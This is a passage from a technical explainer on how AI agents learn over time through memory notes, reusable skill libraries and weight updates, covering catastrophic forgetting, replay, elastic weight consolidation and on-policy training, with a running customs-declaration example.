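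An agent may also keep using an outdated lesson because it has worked many times before, such as the note on Supplier X after the supplier has corrected its template. When two of KEEL's lessons about past failures match a task equally well, the system ranks the one supported by more tasks higher and considers the date only after that. A lesson with a year of support could therefore outrank last week's correction. Giving lessons an expiry date, or requiring the agent to recheck the product sheet every few months, would limit the harm from outdated lessons.

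### Whether stronger models use notes better

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that access to memory files improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. The ratio doesn't show how large either gain was, or whether Fable 5 gained more because it wrote better notes or because it used them better.

Fan and colleagues' newer results also suggest that weak models have trouble using notes. KEEL raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.7 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17.5, but lowered that of Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, from 37.3% to 28.9%. Haiku also ran without extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Above some minimum level, though, a stronger model doesn't necessarily gain more, because a model that already does well has less to learn from its notes. GPT-5.6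 Sol started at 59.6%, well ahead of Opus 4.6, but gained only 6 points, and both models finished at 65.7%.

Notes that help the model that wrote them may not help another model. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the game Slay the Spire 2. For each decision, the harness built a new prompt from the rules, the current state of the game, summaries of past games and a library of strategic advice, without showing the agent its own log. Gemini 3.1 Pro won six of ten games with this memory and three of ten without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then gave the memory from Gemini's games to two other models. Neither won a game, but on a scale where a win counts as 100, Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8.

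The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* concluded that such memories don't transfer well. Five games per condition can't establish that, especially when one model improved. In the banking experiment described earlier, each model did better with the other's rules than with no memory. The content may explain the difference, since a bank's rule is the same for every reader, while advice on a card game may suit only some players' styles. Goyal and Ray's results fit this explanation. When one model inherited another's memory, facts in a fixed format worked almost exactly as well as the model's own. Free-text notes raised accuracy by 9.9 points when passed between the models in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. The note on Supplier X's weight field should therefore still work after a change of model, but the importer would do well to retest any broader advice.

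### What products keep between sessions

Commercial products mostly use the simpler parts of this cycle, as Claude Code does with its note files and index. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic offers a Memory Tool, which saves important information in external files, and Context Editing, which removes outdated tool results from the context. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own test these features cut token use in a 100-round web search by 84%. This reduction within one long task doesn't show that an agent does the next task better. Mastra, an open-source framework, condenses conversations into short notes that it keeps outside the context window.

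Developers can also add a ready-made memory system such as Mem0, Letta or LangMem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested these three and four other published methods with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5. The performance of all seven fell from its peak in at least one setting as the updates continued. An importer that measures the improvement a week after installing such a system may therefore be measuring it near its peak.

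## Libraries of reusable skills

A skill lists the steps to take and when to take them, whereas a note leaves the agent to work out what to do. Some steps may be code, which the importer can test on past shipments before the agent relies on it.

The customs agent could replace both its note on Supplier X and its over-broad rule about all suppliers with one skill. Its description reads, "Use when a packing list gives only one weight." The steps are:

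1. Run a script that multiplies the number of units by the unit weight on the product sheet.
2. If the packing list's figure is within 1% of the result, enter it as the net weight and take the gross weight from the waybill.
3. Otherwise, enter the packing list's figure as the gross weight and the script's result as the net weight.
4. Check that the gross weight is higher than the net weight and that packaging makes up no more than a fifth of it. If either check fails, stop and ask the clerk.

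For Supplier X, the script returns 500 kg, which matches the packing list, so the agent enters 500 kg net and 540 kg gross. For Supplier Z, it returns 580 kg but the packing list shows 620 kg, so the agent enters 580 kg net and 620 kg gross, as the clerk did. The importer can keep both shipments as tests and rerun them whenever somebody edits the skill. Because the skill doesn't name any suppliers, it would keep working if Supplier X corrected its template.

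### From Minecraft programs to folders of instructions

The best-known early library of this kind belonged to Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft. Its language model wrote short programs for tasks such as collecting wood, ran them in the game and used the error messages to fix them. The harness stored each working program with a description and retrieved it when a later task looked similar. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could reuse the one for collecting wood.

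Most agents now use a looser format, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 and released as an open standard. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI's Codex among the platforms that have adopted it. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name and description followed by instructions. A skill may also include advice on checking the result, and separate files with scripts, templates or examples, according to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

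The agent first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, and opens a skill's full file if it judges the skill relevant. This saves space in the context window, but the agent may never open a skill with a poor description. Public collections have grown quickly. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of 2,179 listed skills on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February.

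### WikiSkill: logs, a wiki and tested skills

People write most skills by hand, but an agent can also write them from its own work. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, keep three kinds of record: complete logs that nobody may edit, a wiki of lessons from those logs, and the active skills. Each round of learning has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current skills in its prompt. It can't read the wiki.
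2. A model in the role of maintainer reads up to five failed logs and three successful ones, and updates the wiki's pages on recurring failures and useful strategies.
3. A model in the role of proposer consults the wiki, the logs and the results of earlier proposals. It then suggests one new skill or one edit to an existing skill.
4. The harness tries the change on separate validation tasks. It keeps the change only if the score beats the previous best, and otherwise restores the old skills.
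5. The harness records the proposal and its score in the wiki, which it never rolls back.

In one run on the household simulation ALFWorld, the agent kept picking up objects and putting them back. The first proposed skill, "goal-directed-action", didn't improve the validation score. The proposer, which had a record of that failure, then wrote a more concrete rule against returning an object to the place it came from, and this rule passed.

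Tang and colleagues compared WikiSkill with Trace2Skill, EvoSkill and SkillOpt, which also write skills from logs and test their changes but don't keep a separate wiki. The table gives average scores on new tasks from five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, web search, spreadsheets, long documents and ALFWorld.

| Model | No skills | Best of the three rivals | WikiSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 26.2% | 35.2% | 38.5% |
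| Qwen-3.5-9B | 29.9% | 42.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 39.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.3% | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 49.5% | 56.1% | 68.1% |

The wiki accounts for much of the gain. On four of the benchmarks, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4% without skills, 48.7% with skills developed without a wiki, and 63.7% with the full method. A record of failed proposals seems worth keeping even when the skills are discarded.

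The acceptance test is fairly weak because the validation sets contained only 10 to 40 tasks. On the smallest set, one extra correct answer was enough to approve a change. But the researchers ran the process three times and scored the results on separate tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain the average gains. The method also needs tasks with known answers, such as declarations that somebody has checked in the importer's case.

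Some of the skills suited only the model that wrote them. Spreadsheet skills written by Qwen-3.5-4B reduced Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%, partly because they prescribed workarounds, such as one-line Python commands, that the stronger model didn't need. But mathematics skills written by the same small model raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%.

### EvoLib: learning from the model's own scores

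*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, which learns without being given correct answers. For each task, the harness finds similar entries in the library and samples some of them, favouring those with high importance scores. The model writes several solutions, each with its own sample of entries, and scores them itself. For code it writes its own tests, for mathematics it mainly takes a vote among the solutions, and for agent tasks it judges how many subgoals it has reached. It then extracts skills and written insights from the best solution. It merges each one with the most similar existing entry if the two do the same job, and otherwise adds it as a new entry.

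The weight of an entry $z$ depends on two kinds of gain:

$$w(z)=\tau\,\max_x \mathrm{IG}(z\mid x)+\operatorname*{mean}_x\,\mathrm{FutureIG}(z\mid x)$$

Information gain (IG) is the logarithm of the average score of the solutions to task $x$ from which the model extracted $z$, minus the logarithm of the average score of all its solutions to that task. FutureIG is the same difference between solutions written with $z$ in the prompt and solutions written without it. If declarations score 0.9 on average with the weight skill and 0.6 without it, the skill's FutureIG is $\log(0.9/0.6)\approx 0.41$. The constant $\tau$ is 1 for skills and 0 for insights, so an insight gets credit only for helping later solutions.

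EvoLib raised the accuracy of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, from 57.0% to 77.4% on competition mathematics. Most of this gain came from making many attempts. With the same token budget, o4-mini reached 74.2% by writing independent solutions and keeping the one it rated highest. On one coding benchmark, EvoLib only tied with a method that combines candidate solutions and keeps no library.

Two other benchmarks are closer to continual learning, because the agent attempted each task once, in sequence. On planning puzzles, success rose from 62.8% to 72.8%, compared with 65.0% for the best rival memory method. On simulated science experiments, it rose from 53.3% to 57.4%, barely ahead of the best rival's 56.7%. The model could tell its successes from its failures almost perfectly on the planning puzzles, but a customs agent couldn't be expected to judge its own declarations that well.

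*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns skills from users' repeated requests instead of from task scores. A model looks for lasting preferences in a user's messages, compares each candidate skill with the closest existing one, and then adds the candidate, merges it or discards it. The system extracted 1,858 skills from about 22,500 long conversations. One of them, for rewriting text, had been revised 34 times. These counts don't show whether the skills improved the answers.

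### Skills written by people and by models

Models are still much worse than people at writing skills. Zhong and colleagues had six Claude and Gemini models write skills for 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for vulnerabilities. Each model started from the task's instructions and one example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 100 variants of the tasks. It solved 10.2% without a skill, 27–31% with model-written skills (depending on how the models produced them), and 74.5% with skills written by people.

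The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the choice of tasks favours the human-written skills. The researchers kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill and had solved at least once with the human-written one.

The model-written skills covered about 40% of the key points needed for a task, compared with 93% for the human-written ones. A third of the human-written skills came with scripts, but almost none of the model-written ones did. The model-written skills worked about as well on new variants as on the original example, so fitting one example too closely wasn't the main problem. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, and skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 were on average no better than those written by Sonnet 4.6.

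Outside feedback helped in a longer test on office tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over four rounds when the skill writer could question a teacher that had access to the human-written skill. When the skill writer only reviewed its own attempts, accuracy rose once and then fell sharply. But in the main comparison, which allowed fewer rounds, skills written with a teacher's help did slightly worse than skills written in a single pass, and the agent ignored more of the teacher-assisted skills.

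A skill writer also needs to know which past runs succeeded. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written from three successful runs and two failed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.6% of a set of command-line tasks with these skills, compared with 50.0% with no skill. When the writer saw the same runs but wasn't told which had failed, Gemini solved only 40.0%. For the importer, a skill based on a declaration that cleared only because nobody weighed the container could therefore be harmful.

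### How a relevant skill can do harm

Even skills written by people can make an agent worse. Dong and colleagues report that in SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks with matching skills, curated skills raised average success but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. To find out why, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with a skill, without one, and with similar public skills. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with one skill but succeeded without it or with another. In 182 more, the agent succeeded, but the skill more than doubled the tokens or time the agent needed. Because they were looking for failures, these cases show how skills do harm but are weak evidence of how often they do.

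Only 2 of the 125 failures came from applying a skill to the wrong kind of task. In 82, the skill was on the right subject but led the agent to do a required part wrongly or leave it out. One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent following the skill did not multiply by 100. In another, the skill's example showed how to configure a document search but not how to choose a model, so the agent left out the model setting the task required. The customs skill assumes kilograms and would go wrong in a similar way if a supplier used pounds, but the packaging check would stop the agent because packaging would seem to make up more than half of the total weight.

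The most common cause of extra cost was unnecessary checking, such as repeating tests after the work was finished. A skill's author may add a long checklist for difficult cases, and the agent then follows it on easy ones too.

Jiang and colleagues found that agents given skills distilled from past runs succeeded 61.9% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% for agents with no past experience and 55.9% for agents given cleaned-up logs of the same runs. The average for skills includes those written entirely from failed runs, which lowered success in all six settings tested.

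A language model then compared the runs to identify how the skills worked. They gave the agent a reliable procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing facts in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but errors in the underlying algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The agent misapplied or ignored the skill in 10% of the runs with skills. Skills may supply missing facts more often inside a firm, since public benchmarks contain few local details like Supplier X's packing lists.

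### What happens as the library grows

An agent with many skills often fails to open the ones it needs. Liu and colleagues gave three open models 82 tasks with the right skills installed, then added unrelated skills. The share of needed skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% with none added to 27.4% with 1,000 added, when they opened no skill in about half of the runs. The share of tasks they solved at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%.

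When the models only had to choose skills from the same library of more than 1,000, without doing the task, they still picked 73.9% of the ones they needed. During the task, their attention seems to have gone to the work itself. On a subset of ten tasks, replacing the text about unrelated skills with meaningless placeholders recovered most of the lost performance, even though the prompt stayed about as long. A harness can therefore help by choosing a few skills before the agent starts. With 1,000 unrelated skills installed, this raised the GLM-5 model's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%.

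Researchers have not agreed on how large a library can grow before it becomes too large. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the drop in performance came between one and ten skills, with little further change up to thirty. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old, chose the right skill over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills but only about 20% of the time with 200. Jiang and colleagues saw no drop in task success with up to 100 skills, although the agents opened many irrelevant ones.

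Search picks the wrong skill more often when a library contains similar ones. In Jiang and colleagues' test of embedding search, the top result among 100 skills was correct 93.2% of the time when the others were dissimilar, but only 53.4% when they were similar. *Skill++* (2026) attributes 70% of selection errors in a growing library to similar, overly general or duplicate skills. It addresses this by rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar skills. An importer that saved a separate skill for every supplier would have this problem, which is another reason to prefer one procedure that covers all suppliers.

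Skills can also contradict each other or the agent's standing instructions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), which draws on 138,000 public skill files, lists such conflicts among the reasons skills fail, along with assumptions about the skill author's computer. With the customs skill, the agent takes the gross weight from the waybill, but another skill might forbid this for shared containers, where the waybill covers several importers' goods. The agent would then need a rule about which skill takes priority.

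Skills also break when the tools they depend on change. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 selected software releases, each of which had made part of a skill set outdated, with a median of 92 lines affected. Six leading agents tried to update the skills using the official list of code changes. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that rewards changing every outdated line and leaving valid ones alone. Some missed files that needed changes, while others rewrote too much. An agent may keep following an outdated skill because nothing in it shows that the instructions are old.

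*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes listing the assumptions a skill needs in order to run and testing them regularly. A skill may still work after a documentation page moves but fail after a service's address changes. Separating these two kinds of change produced no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had broken, while simpler checks had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The importer could check each morning that the filing system still has a gross weight field and that product sheets still give unit weights.

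### Expertise that is hard to write as a procedure

Zhong and colleagues found that model-written skills help most when work follows a clear, repeatable sequence, and that they can lower performance on open-ended tasks. On tasks such as organising messy files, Sonnet solved 16.7% without a skill and 4–15% with model-written skills. With skills written by people, it solved 65.0% of these tasks and 66.7% of creative tasks such as posters and poems. The models therefore left out a good deal of useful guidance that people were able to write down. However, the benchmark scores all of this work with automatic checks, which can count the lines of a poem but can't measure its quality.

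Skills help less when the familiar method is wrong and the agent has to find another, as the persistent algorithm errors suggest. They also can't contain the tacit judgement that Patel emphasised, such as the clerk's feel for which discrepancies matter to customs officers. A skill could list the cases the clerk has flagged so far, but a new kind of discrepancy would still have to go to the clerk. Training the model on the clerk's decisions might capture some of that judgement, but it would risk catastrophic forgetting.

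## Why training on new work erases old abilities

A neural network's abilities share weights. This lets the network apply what it learned from one case to another, but it also means that training on corrected customs declarations can damage unrelated skills.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this forgetting can be. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 6 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the ones had fallen to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually.

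### Two tasks that share two weights

Training usually works by gradient descent, the kind of update that TTT-E2E makes as it reads. When a network with weights $w$ that has learned task A trains on task B, each step is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_B(w)$$

Here $L_B$ is the error, or loss, on task B, and the step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. The formula doesn't include task A, so a step can make the network worse at task A.

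Suppose that a network has only two weights and that the losses are

$$L_A=\tfrac12\left(10w_1^2+0.1w_2^2\right),\qquad L_B=\tfrac12\left(w_1+w_2-2\right)^2$$

Training on A ends at (0, 0), where A's loss is zero. A's loss is a hundred times more sensitive to $w_1$ than to $w_2$. B only requires the two weights to add up to 2. Starting from (0, 0), B's gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until it reaches (1, 1). This solves B completely but raises A's loss to 5.05, almost all of it because $w_1$ moved. The point (0.02, 1.98) also solves B completely, with an A loss of only 0.20, but training on B does not favour it because B's loss is equally low at both points.

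One solution is to add A's loss as a penalty and minimise $L_A+L_B$. At the minimum, $10w_1=0.1w_2=2-w_1-w_2$, which gives roughly (0.02, 1.80).

| Weights | A's loss | B's loss | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B: (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain descent on B: (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 | 1.41 |
| With A's loss as a penalty: (0.02, 1.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.80 |

The penalty prevents nearly all the damage to A and leaves a small error on B, even though the weights move further than they do under plain gradient descent. Forgetting therefore depends more on the direction the weights move than on the distance.

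### Protecting the weights that matter

In practice, the old data may no longer be available when the new training begins. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which replaces A's loss with an estimate made beforehand. Training on B then minimises

$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^A\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^A$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ estimates the curvature of A's loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when weight $i$ moves. In the example, the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, so with $\lambda=1$ the formula gives exactly the penalty used above. In a real network the penalty is only an approximation, because it treats each weight separately and is accurate only near the old weights. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025)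 replicated the original paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting on small image tasks but made new learning slightly less efficient.

Estimating $F_i$ requires examples of every ability that needs protection. These are easy to collect for a network that has learned two image tasks. A large language model, however, can translate Portuguese, refuse dangerous requests and lay out a table, and nobody has a complete list of its other abilities. Any ability missing from the examples is protected only by chance. The method also has to store a copy of the old weights and a curvature value for each weight.

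### Replaying old data

Replay mixes examples of old work into the new training. If the customs agent trained on Supplier X's declarations together with a sample of other suppliers' declarations, each training step would reflect both. But the developers of most language models don't publish their training data, and any sample small enough to be practical may leave out examples of rare abilities. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) could replay original data because its starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, has public post-training data. It also used examples that the model generated itself.

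A language model can produce its own replay data because it learned to write text like its training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost each old task as it learned the next. When its training also included examples of the old tasks that it had generated before each new stage, it forgot none of them.

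They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself removed almost all of this loss. But training it to reproduce text from another model's training data made it forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did, perhaps because that text was also new to it. Most of their other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters (weights). Text that a model generates without a prompt would seldom include a customs form, so this kind of replay may protect common abilities better than rare ones.

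Replay can't help much if the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two small models that had learned mostly English. The one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which had nearly filled its capacity, and it got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved. Developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, so an importer that chose one for its low price might find it harder to teach.

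### Giving each task its own weights

If tasks don't share weights, training on one can't damage another. In the two-weight example, freezing $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adding a third weight for B alone would bring both losses to zero. French describes early networks that did something similar by assigning unfamiliar input to unused units. But the less a network's internal representations overlap, the worse it tends to generalise.

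For language models, this idea usually takes the form of adapters, which are detachable sets of extra weights, but an attached adapter affects everything the model does. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a common kind of adapter called LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports severe forgetting with LoRA on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Replay combined with a penalty on changed predictions cut the forgetting more than sevenfold, without reducing how much the models learned.

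Separate weights also require the harness to identify the task, and many requests need old and new abilities at once. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about how to format its answers. Across the study's models, fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. A customs agent could similarly learn the correct cargo weights but enter them in a format that the filing system rejects.

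### RL's Razor

All of these remedies need some stand-in for the old tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict forgetting from the new task alone. They compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as a person or another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

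Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of training settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As performance on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

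Forgetting tracked how far training had changed the model's outputs on the new task, which they measured as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

This is the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before training, $\pi_0$, and after it, $\pi$, on inputs $x$ from task B.

They tested this measure against others in a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%, which fits the two-weight example. For the language models,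 the KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches, which supervised training can also reach with the right examples.

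Reinforcement learning changes the outputs less than supervised training does. Suppose the customs agent fills in a gross weight as "540 kg" 60% of the time, as "540.0 kg" 30% of the time and wrongly as "500 kg" 10% of the time. Rewarding either correct form would ideally raise the first two to about 67% and 33%, keeping their ratio. But if the clerk always writes "540.0 kg", supervised training on the clerk's declarations pushes that form towards 100%. Both methods remove the error, but supervised training also removes the correct form that the agent used most often. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is about 0.11 for reinforcement learning and 1.20 for supervised training.

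Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence of this kind. The proof uses the divergence from new to old, whereas their best predictor of forgetting uses the divergence from old to new, but in the small network both predicted forgetting about equally well. An experiment on the chemistry questions supported the explanation. Training on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

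*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible explanation of how changing a model's outputs on one task could damage its performance on another. They proved that in a simple linear model, learning a teacher's preferred wording can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, and so cause errors on an earlier task even when every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning that accepts any correct wording leaves the boundary in place. Their model is far simpler than a language model, so the proof shows only that the mechanism is possible.

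### Replications and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same difference between the two methods in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows, in percentage points, how much Llama 3.1 8B improved on each new task and how much its average score on other tasks fell.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
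|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had produced still caused severe forgetting, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model already did.

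The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, which would explain only about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another. Each comparison included only six trained models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that changes in a model's outputs don't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

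Supervised fine-tuning may also have looked worse than it is because of the training settings researchers chose. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, point out that the settings that produce the highest score on the new task can cause catastrophic forgetting, even when other settings work almost as well and cause little forgetting. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) lowered the new-task score by about 1 point but preserved 9 more points of old ability. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment in the table above, where Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and hardly damaged old abilities.

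Joshi and colleagues then chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. They compared supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model makes its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that can see the example answer. On chemistry questions, supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, self-distillation was clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it could still forget catastrophically if the learning rate was wrong.

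This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size and compared the best results. A lower learning rate isn't always safer, either. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of training on reasoning lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate five times lower, the score fell to 40.5%, and the model also learned less mathematics. The two-weight example doesn't explain why the learning rate matters, since plain descent would end at (1, 1) with smaller steps too. So far, on-policy training seems to leave more room for error, but careful supervised training can sometimes do as well.

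Careful training requires testing old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither how far the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the harmful runs from the others. Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests led them to the same settings as their full set of nine tests, because most old abilities rose and fell together. An importer could therefore check for general damage with just those three kinds of test, but might still miss the loss of an unusual skill that none of them covered.

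Some of the lost ability may still be in the network. Joshi and colleagues saw most of the decline in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while scores on multiple-choice questions fell less. French describes a similar finding in early networks, which could sometimes relearn seemingly forgotten material very quickly.

### When a network stops learning

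A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of image tasks in turn. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, and the researchers tested the networks on each one immediately after training, so forgetting couldn't explain a fall in scores. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

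The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It did well until the researchers changed the floor's friction, and then adapted worse with each change. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of the units in its network had become almost inactive.

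Dohare and colleagues prevented this with continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values. Keeping the weights small also helped. A network needs some spare units to learn with, but resetting a unit that an old skill occasionally uses would presumably damage that skill.

The clearest evidence in language models comes from small ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. They regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight. The larger models at first got better at learning it, but eventually every model got worse. Three of the smaller ones also declined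 when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task weren't the only cause. The researchers found inactive units, larger weights, and attention that was spread too thinly or focused too narrowly, but none of these consistently matched the decline.

Larger models lasted longer. The researchers fitted the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began, $T$, to the number of parameters, $P$:

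$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, which found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues found no consistent problem at that size after 2 trillion.

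A single importer is unlikely to reach these limits. At 300 million tokens every six months, its agent would need about eight years to produce even one 5-billion-token block. A developer that kept updating one model for all its customers would reach the limits much sooner. But the formula describes models learning to predict ordinary text, and the robot's collapse suggests that reinforcement learning could cause problems after a different amount of training.

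## Updating the weights while keeping old abilities

To teach an agent through its weights, a firm has to turn a record of its work into training and keep the new training from damaging what the model already does well. For a month of customs declarations, the importer would go through five steps:

1. Select the sessions that contain evidence about the result, such as those in which the clerk opened the packing list. Leave out confidential material and calls to the model that weren't part of the job, such as tidying its notes.
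2. Label or score them. A corrected declaration supplies the right answer, while a complaint supplies at least a low score.
3. Train a copy of the model on the result.
4. Test the copy on new declarations and on old abilities.
5. Release it, and keep the previous weights in case it does worse in use.

Choosing which examples to train on can itself distort what the model learns. If the importer trains only on declarations that the clerk corrected, most examples will contain a packing list with a wrong weight, and the model may learn to treat packing lists in general as unreliable. Researchers have worked mostly on the third step.

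### A model that teaches itself

A corrected declaration suits supervised fine-tuning. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning does, but it needs a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train on-policy from worked examples alone. Their method relies on in-context learning, since a model that is shown an example can often solve a task it would otherwise get wrong.

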